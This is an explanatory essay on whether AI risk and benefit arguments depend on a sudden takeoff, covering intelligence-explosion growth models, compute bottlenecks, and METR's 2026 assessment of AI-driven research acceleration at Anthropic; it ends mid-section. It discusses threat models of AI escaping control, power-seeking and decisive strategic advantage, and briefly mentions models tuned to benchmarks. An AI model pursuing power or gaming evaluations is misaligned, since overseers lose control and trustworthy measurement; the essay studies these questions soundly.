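# Do the risk and benefit cases for advanced AI depend on a sudden leap in capability?

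## What counts as a sudden leap, and how a case can depend on one

Some people claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Another claim is that it could bring transformative benefits, meaning gains in health, science or income comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Both claims often come as stories about superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best human experts at nearly every cognitive task. In many of these stories, a machine goes from roughly human ability to being beyond anyone's control, or curing every disease, within months. Some of the arguments behind the stories fail if the change takes thirty years, while others are barely affected. Telling them apart requires defining some terms first, because writers on the subject use "sudden" and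 "fast" to mean several different things.

The idea of a sudden leap is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds it in Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good explained how this might happen. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It would design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Good saw promise as well as danger in this, and the paper's abstract begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later drew on this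 passage. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the event the Singularity, a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and expected it between 2005 and 2030. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff as the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and classified takeoffs by how long they last. Slow takeoffs last decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but could not exclude a slow one.

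### Three routes to the same level

Bostrom's categories describe how long the transition takes, but the shape of the path also matters. Suppose a single scale measures AI ability, with a competent professional at 50 and superintelligence at 100. Three imaginary worlds all start at 20 on this scale and reach 100 in year 20.

| Year | Gradual growth | Fast continuous growth | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
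| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 15 | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| 16 | 84 | 37 | 36 |
| 17 | 88 | 41 | 37 |
| 18 | 92 | 50 | 38 |
| 19 | 96 | 68 | 39 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Warning (time from 50 to 100) | 12.5 years | 2 years | none |

With gradual growth, AI gains four points every year. People live alongside machines of professional ability for more than a decade before superintelligence arrives, so they have time to make mistakes and try again.

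In fast continuous growth, capability never jumps, but progress that once took years comes to take months. Here AI gains one point a year until year 15, after which the annual gain roughly doubles each year. In the final year it gains 32 points, so progress that once took a year takes about eleven days. People have two years between the professional level and superintelligence. A careful observer might have a little more time, but the first sign of trouble is a gain of two points in year 16 instead of the usual one, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

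A discontinuity is a single jump that puts a measure many years ahead of its previous trend. In the last column, the scale goes from 40 one day to 100 the next, with no warning in its earlier values. That jump equals sixty years of progress at the old rate.

In everyday speech, "sudden leap" can mean either fast continuous growth or a discontinuity, which causes a good deal of confusion. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away. Davidson's model contained no discontinuity, but most people would call what it forecast a leap. AI went from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within another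 year.

In the table, the gradual world has the more capable AI for almost the whole twenty years. In year 15, its AI stands at 80, compared with 35 in the other two worlds. So a slow takeoff does not necessarily mean that powerful AI comes late. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues something similar about Bostrom's own curve: if AI speeds up research before it reaches human level, the takeoff is smoother, and progress along the whole curve takes less time for the same difficulty of research.

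Identifying a sudden leap requires the right scale for measuring capability. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a long-running dispute between two AI safety researchers, imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything in society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200, although the rate of growth is the same. This is a threshold effect, an abrupt change in consequences produced by a smooth change in capability, and people living through one could easily mistake it for a discontinuity.

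### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano, one of the two researchers in that dispute, tried to settle what "slow" means by defining it in terms of economic growth. In his February 2018 blog post *Takeoff Speeds*, he called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reproduces the definition.

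World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 per cent. Christiano's "slow" takeoff therefore includes a period of growth several times faster than today's, and in the terms above it is closer to fast continuous growth than to gradual growth. His test is only whether the world passes through the 19 per cent stage on its way to the 100 per cent stage.

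World output has usually doubled over some period before it first doubled in a quarter of that time. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, checked this pattern against estimates of world output that reach far back into prehistory. It found two apparent exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one around the beginning of agriculture. Data from those periods are sparse, so the finding is better evidence about the last five thousand years than about the exceptions.

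*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows why the word "slow" should give little comfort. In its example, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as large. If human output is constant, total output grew by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 per cent in the four years before that. The economy almost doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling. Yet at the start of the four years AI produced about one per cent of what people did, and the first year's growth of 2 per cent would not have looked odd to a finance minister.

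### Ability, use and power

Bostrom's clock times what AI can do, while Christiano's test times economic output, which rises only when people put AI to work. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into products, habits and institutions, can lag far behind ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, treats rapid progress inside laboratories with slow diffusion as a separate scenario, which some researchers find especially worrying because outsiders would see so little of it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's opponent in the dispute, seriously thinks the world could end before ordinary buyers can get a self-driving car, because regulators can delay the car but would have no say over the catastrophe. Economic growth would then look ordinary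 almost to the end, so Christiano's test would classify the takeoff as fast however smoothly the underlying ability had grown.

A sudden leap in capability is different from a sudden shift in power. Many writers worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate the world. Because a lead is relative, the balance of power between five rivals may not change if they all leap in the same month. Power can also shift quickly while capability improves slowly. A government that gives an AI system command of its weapons changes who holds power in an afternoon, even if the system has not improved.

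Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a companion to the 2018 post, puts the disagreement largely in these terms. Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world already by the time very powerful AI arrives. The opposing camp, as Christiano describes it, pictures a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The two sides disagree more about what the world looks like just before very powerful AI arrives than about how fast AI improves afterward.

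### What a flood can show about needing speed

An argument can depend on speed to different degrees, which is easier to see with an example outside AI. A river that is going to rise three metres may do so in an hour or over a week.

The conclusion that the campers asleep on the bank will drown depends on the water rising in an hour. If it took a week, they would pack up and go home. The argument fails without the premise about speed, so that premise is necessary.

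The conclusion "the hospital will lose patients" can come true in a slow flood or a fast one, but it is much more likely in a fast one, so speed amplifies its probability. A week is enough time to move everyone if the ambulances come, the roads stay open and the director believes the forecast, but an hour almost certainly is not.

The claim that a flood will ruin the ground floors holds whether the water rises quickly or slowly. So does the claim, on the benefit side, that the fields will get fresh silt. An argument of this kind depends on speed only for its timing.

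The test, then, is to assume that AI reaches the same level of capability more slowly, and see how much of the conclusion still holds. People tend to forget to keep the level the same, because someone who says AI will progress slowly often also means that it will stop short of superintelligence. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a view about direction with a view about speed and scale, and that the best sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction. But speed and scale are also separate from each other. If a risk or benefit requires AI to reach 100 on the invented scale, the case for it still holds if AI gets there more slowly, but not if AI stops at 70.

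Whether a change is sudden also depends on what its speed is compared with. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an explosion would leave institutions without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that AI improving itself would probably speed up whatever creates risk more than whatever reduces it, such as safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's understanding of what is going on. If everything sped up equally, there would be fewer months of warning, but the odds of a bad outcome would not obviously get worse.

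An argument that predicts a sudden disaster does not necessarily assume a sudden rise in ability, because a gradual rise can also cause disaster suddenly when it crosses a threshold. Water behind a levee can rise a centimetre an hour for days without flooding the town, then spill over the top and flood it within hours.

Authors rarely mark which of their premises are about speed, so a reader has to apply the test to each one. The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts little weight on rapid escalation or self-improvement. As summarized in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), its premises concern what AI systems can do, whether they seek power and whether that ends in permanent human disempowerment, and none of them mentions speed. Carlsmith also warns that trial and error will be hard with such systems, because a single error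 may be too costly, as one escape of an engineered virus would be. Forethought's worry is that there is too little time between trials, and a slower pace answers much of it. More time would not make the error Carlsmith describes less costly, so a slower pace helps there only to the extent that people use the extra time to make a first error less likely.

### Smith's three years

The economics blogger Noah Smith describes a case that is hard to classify. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) says that AI went from failing at addition to solving problems beyond human mathematicians in about three years, and that this does not count as an intelligence explosion. The post quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who recalls that models in 2023 could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel's end point is an AI solving one of the Millennium Prize problems,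 a famous set of open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours.

By the definitions above, the improvement in mathematics between 2023 and 2026 is correctly not called an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop, and a big improvement can have other causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, strictly defines a software-driven explosion as progress that accelerates and sustains itself while computing power and human labour stay fixed. Both changed over those years. Even a working loop might not produce an explosion, since *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for loops that only multiply the speed of progress and for loops that fizzle out. The improvement is also too narrow, because Good's machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity and mathematics is only one of them.

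Still, this was a leap in the ordinary sense of the word. For mathematical ability alone, it was at least fast continuous growth, and it would count as a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's timescale. It doesn't count as a takeoff under Christiano's test, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

"Intelligence explosion" names a cause, but many of the arguments that use the phrase need only an effect. If an argument requires AI that beats the best experts at some important task, three years of very fast growth would be enough, whatever drove it. AI's progress in mathematics is not an example of a machine pulling ahead at everything within days, if an argument requires that. Smith's remark is also a reason for caution about the two years of warning in the invented table, when the scale is above 50. People could spend much of that time arguing over whether anything unusual was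 happening.

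## How automated AI research could speed itself up

Good concluded that once a machine could design machines better than people can, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His case for this takes up a single paragraph, and jefftk (2026) reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* never having seen anyone cite Good's paper for anything else.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the premises make it plausible that each machine is better than the last but don't establish by how much. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points of ability and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds twenty points. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the missing quantity as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much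 new ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

Bostrom expressed the same idea as an equation, which Thorstad (2024) sets out in *Against the singularity hypothesis*: the rate at which intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. An AI that works on its own design increases optimisation power as it improves.

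If doubling a system's intelligence doubles its optimisation power, and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Exponential growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. To get an explosion, Bostrom made the stronger assumption that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent finds the next unit of improvement half as hard. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

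### More researchers from the same chips

Nobody has a good unit for intelligence, so recent models of the loop mostly track the efficiency of AI software. For example, an AI that can do the work of a company's research staff might find a way to get the same quality of work from half the computation. The company could then run twice as many AI researchers, or somewhat better ones, on the same chips, and these would look for the next improvement.

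According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can copy an AI and run the copies side by side. This doesn't require a new chip factory, which is a large part of why people take seriously the idea that AI research could speed itself up. By September 2026, those people included scientists at AI companies. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports a joint warning about it from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

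Whether the loop speeds up depends on a race between two effects, and a short equation captures it. *A* is the efficiency of the software and *L* is the amount of research labour:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The growth rate is a percentage, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes the equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

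The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 52 per cent. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* slows the same researchers' progress by 24 per cent.

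In Jones's model, better technology does not directly produce more researchers, and progress gradually slows if the population is constant. With AI, research labour (*L*) becomes the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software (*A*). If the number of chips is constant, doubling *A* also doubles *L*, and the equation then gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows if λ is smaller, and stays exponential only if the two are equal.

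Bostrom's assumption corresponds to the extreme case in which λ is 1, so doubling the workforce doubles the rate of progress, and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

### A worked example

Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes twelve months. There are then twice as many AI researchers, which raises the pace of research by 52 per cent, but the remaining ideas are harder, which cuts it by 24 per cent. Overall, the pace rises by about 15 per cent, so the second doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the first. The same ratio applies to every later doubling.

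Suppose that research also needs experiments, that labour and experimental compute matter equally, and that the compute is fixed. This halves the weight of labour in the equation, from 0.6 to 0.3. Doubling the researchers now raises the pace of research by only 23 per cent, which is too little to make up for new ideas getting harder to find, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last.

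| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 | Months needed, labour's weight halved to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| 6th | 6.0 | 17.0 |
| 11th | 3.0 | 24.0 |
| First ten together | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |

In the middle column, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 7.7 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* doubts that anyone in the field expects the real quantity to become infinite. The claim is only that the curve may fit well for a while, possibly across a very large range of ability, before some limit takes over. The right-hand column shows no explosion, although the AI researchers are just as good and ideas run out no faster.

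In the middle column, the pace takes almost four years to double, which is also less dramatic than the word "explosion" suggests. The pace accelerates only if λ exceeds β, and the size of the gap determines whether the acceleration would seem sudden. With Bostrom's values, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would be complete in two years.

A large one-off increase in research labour can matter more than the feedback loop. Suppose the right-hand column describes progress before automation, and automation then multiplies research labour by a thousand, roughly GovAI's step from thousands of researchers to millions. Even with labour's weight at 0.3, progress becomes eight times as fast. Each doubling still takes 7 per cent longer than the one before, but ten doublings now take 21 months instead of almost fourteen years. Growth is then fast and continuous,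 without an intelligence explosion. The speed-up would be more gradual if companies automated the work over several years. The calculation also assumes that the 0.3 exponent, which suits ordinary changes in staff, still holds for a thousandfold change.

### Are a million copies worth a million researchers?

The case for a low λ comes mainly from the futurist Ramez Naam. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he doubts that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel can add dramatically to what AI can do. Copies of one model have a weakness as a research staff, since they are more likely to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes than human researchers, who have more varied educations.

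The penalty in λ is for adding researchers who work at the same time, though, and software can also make each researcher faster. A person who thinks ten times as fast doesn't have to coordinate with nine colleagues. Patel, in a passage that Smith quotes, says that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed. The λ that economists measure in human laboratories is too pessimistic if better software mostly increases speed, but Naam's doubts apply in full if it mostly increases the number of copies. GovAI concludes from preliminary evidence that the loop could overcome both diminishing returns to research labour and tasks that are hard to automate, but nobody has yet tested this by running a research laboratory with a million staff, human or AI.

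### Experiments need chips too

A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to test it, usually by training a model. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many researchers cannot run a thousand times as many experiments of the same size, so most of them would have to wait for chips.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a general model of this problem, in which AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from the one behind the growth equation.) Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the last tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Such a bottleneck rules out a takeoff in which progress accelerates without limit, but a tenfold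 speed-up still fits ten years of progress into one.

Clever researchers can partly get around the queue by choosing better experiments, but this helps only so much because it doesn't shorten the test itself. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) demonstrates this limit with simulations, while allowing that purely digital work is much less constrained. More efficient software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If each doubling of *A* halves the computation needed for a given test, the same chips can run twice as many tests. The supply of experiments then grows along with the supply of researchers, and the result is again the one in the middle column of the worked example.

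More efficient software can make up for a limited supply of chips only if small experiments remain informative. Some methods that help small models fail in large ones. If the only convincing test is a training run close in size to the company's largest, a fixed stock of chips allows a fixed number of such tests, however efficient the software becomes.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put the matter to the data in their 2025 paper *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for the years 2014 to 2024 and estimated how easily research labour can replace research compute, a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution. Above one, labour can stand in for compute, and a flood of AI researchers keeps progress going on the same chips. Below one, compute eventually becomes a hard ceiling. (The worked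 example, where labour merely loses half its weight, assumes a value of exactly one.)

In their basic model, labour and compute were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing scale of the most advanced models, the two became complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. The sample is small, with four companies over ten years, and the result depends on the same question about small experiments that the data were supposed to help answer. These data therefore don't justify confidence in either direction about the compute bottleneck.

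Time is also a constraint. The growth equation assumes that every improvement takes effect as soon as someone finds it, but a company first has to train the new system, test it and put it into use. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum length, growth can never become infinite in a finite time, no matter how quickly the improvements get larger, though it can still be faster than exponential for a while. In the worked example, the doubling time falls to three months after about six years, and at roughly that pace the length of a training run would start to slow growth.

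### How strong is the loop?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce the dispute to one number, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort put into it doubles. The loop accelerates if returns are greater than one. In the notation above, returns are λ divided by β, so they are 1.5 in the worked example without the compute bottleneck and 0.75 with it.

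They compare past growth in AI research effort with the improvement in algorithms. They find it plausible that the returns exceed one, which would be enough for the loop to keep accelerating without additional chips. They also discuss whether the need for fast-growing compute and the time it takes to train new systems could slow the loop. The need for compute also weakens their historical evidence. Computing budgets grew along with the number of AI researchers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the researchers. If much of it came from the additional chips, past returns overstate what researchers could do with a fixed stock.

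Naam (2026) arrives at a far lower figure in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating from the best current data that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If a loop with a strength of one barely keeps going, this estimate puts the actual strength between 0.1 and 0.2. A small error in λ wouldn't close that gap.

Naam's reasons, as Smith summarises them, differ in how long they are likely to hold. One is that AI can so far automate only short stretches of the research process, which weakens as a reason as AI takes on longer tasks. Another is that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability should produce a smaller gain in speed, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute. This is a claim about β, and it would still apply if every researcher were an AI. Naam also saw no acceleration in September 2026.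 In November the evaluation organisation METR reported one at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it. That finding doesn't refute Naam's estimate by itself, because even a weak loop can produce acceleration while automation is still spreading, as the thousandfold push did in the example. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data.

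The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also focus on β. According to Smith, they agree in their November 2026 post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They fit an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

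"Less likely" is the right strength for that conclusion. If ideas get harder to find, β is above zero, which Eth and Davidson's model already assumes. The acceleration stops only if β is larger than λ. In the middle column of the worked example, β is 0.4, so the price of new ideas would rise if the researchers were people on salaries. The price would fall once software improvements supplied the labour, provided 0.6 is the right value for λ.

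Not everyone accepts that ideas are getting harder to find. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, cites a study by Fort and colleagues of more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. The study found that firms were, if anything, getting more ideas per dollar. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and because the study covers business research in general, it is weak evidence about AI algorithms. But it does mean sceptics cannot treat a high β as a settled fact about all research.

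### Thorstad's objection

The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, requires accelerating growth to continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that its defenders have never properly supported that assumption, which is a broader objection than a low estimate of one exponent.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who did not. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Thorstad also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse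 at designing computers.

Bostrom's support for falling recalcitrance is no stronger. He asks readers to suppose that computing systems have doubled in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But the chip industry kept Moore's law going by spending vastly more on research, as its research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. This is decisive against Bostrom's version of the argument, in which β is zero.

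The growing research effort behind Moore's law does not rule out an accelerating loop under the general growth model. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in forty-three years, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, and a loop accelerates if that ratio is above one. Chip progress didn't accelerate this way because denser chips didn't enlarge the research workforce. If they had, at that rate of return, chip research would have sped up sharply. Thorstad is right that ideas get harder to find because of the problem itself, which would slow artificial researchers as much as human ones. Even a small β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, compounds into a large drag over many rounds of improvement, but in a closed loop the workforce compounds over the same rounds.

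Returns to research look much worse in other fields than in chips. Thorstad notes that a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Returns to AI software research could be closer to those for chips or to those for drugs, so estimates for AI itself are better evidence than any analogy.

Thorstad also questions how much the doublings would improve AI's capabilities. Exponential increases in computing power have produced at best steady, linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in software efficiency may well produce similar results.

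Suppose each doubling of *A* adds the same number of points to some measure of ability. In the middle column of the worked example, the eleventh doubling takes a quarter of the time of the first, so ability is then rising four times as fast. Ability still accelerates, but much less than *A* does. This seriously weakens any argument that requires a machine as far above us as we are above mice, which is roughly the level Chalmers has in mind. It matters much less if the argument only needs AI to overtake the best human experts, since that might take a handful of doublings.

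Thorstad also holds that the claim that explosive growth will be sustained is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. The history of population growth gives a good reason for caution. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years, the percentage growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. A larger population produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. Thorstad mentions a well-known 1960 model that extended such a curve and predicted an infinite population in 2026. Instead growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

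A loop of this kind ran for a very long time, but it stopped well before growth became infinite. Steady exponential growth isn't a safe default assumption either. Once AI labour closes the loop, steady growth requires the exponents λ and β to be exactly equal, a condition economists call a knife edge. We should therefore expect some change of pace, but without good estimates of the two exponents, we can't strongly presume that growth would speed up or slow down.

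Thorstad's examples of bottlenecks and physical limits include energy, the cost of chip factories and transistors approaching the size of atoms. These would hold back a loop that needs ever better hardware, but the software loop runs on existing chips and is physically limited by the compute available for experiments. Software also has a ceiling, since no algorithm can improve beyond the best possible one. Nobody knows how many doublings remain before that ceiling, though Thorstad suspects that computer scientists may already be close to it in some areas.

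### More efficient at what?

All of this assumes that better software makes AI better in general. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that in a data centre cut off from the world they would have plenty of code to practise on but little chance to practise the skills used in negotiations, elections or wars. They could generate tests of those skills but couldn't check whether the tests were any good. Even in programming, where the data are best, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one standard test. On this view, even if λ comfortably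 exceeded β, the resulting AI would be an expert mainly in AI research until companies had used it across the economy and collected the results.

Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI research has good measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Breakthroughs in learning methods also tend to spread to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for generating images.

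Data are the harder part of the objection to answer, and Patel concedes that they matter. A study with a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data contributed more than better designs to progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields, and an automated researcher presumably could too. Patel expects AI that is unusually good at this work to make about six years' progress in one year, as much as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

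The study supports Patel on pre-training, where the text already exists and the task is to select from it. Reed's examples are mostly skills whose steps nobody has written down, such as closing an investment deal, and a better filter can't help with those because there is no text to select. So a fast software loop would probably raise ability very unevenly at first, with the largest gains in mathematics, programming and AI research itself, where a machine can check its own answers.

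## Is AI research speeding up now?

The exponents λ and β are hard to estimate, partly because the historical data comes from years when people did nearly all the research. Researchers can also look inside a company that already uses AI heavily and check whether its progress has sped up, as METR did in the autumn of 2026 at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

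METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic had invited them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

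METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and usually an answer that someone can check. METR called the uncertainty high and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI built the original, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). A single benchmark is useful only for a short time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score zero on it, and that before long the best models have all more or less solved it. Linking easy tests to hard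 ones lets researchers compare models released years apart.

AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so the last year brought about two years of progress at the old pace. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. These estimates vary widely because a growth rate for a single year depends on only a few models, so the choice of models matters a lot. In an example from Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in ability with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. With the company's unreleased models included, the data no longer fit that pattern, and the estimate rises from about 1.7 to 1.9.

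When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's pace and 1.9 is the better figure.

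METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Other causes remain possible, such as a better training method that people devised without AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

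Stronger evidence may exist, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR says much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The main conclusion is therefore the judgement of people who saw far more than they could publish, and outsiders can check only the weaker evidence.

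Anthropic had arrived at a similar number. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The document's private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but a factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

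### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress takes roughly ten times the research labour. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

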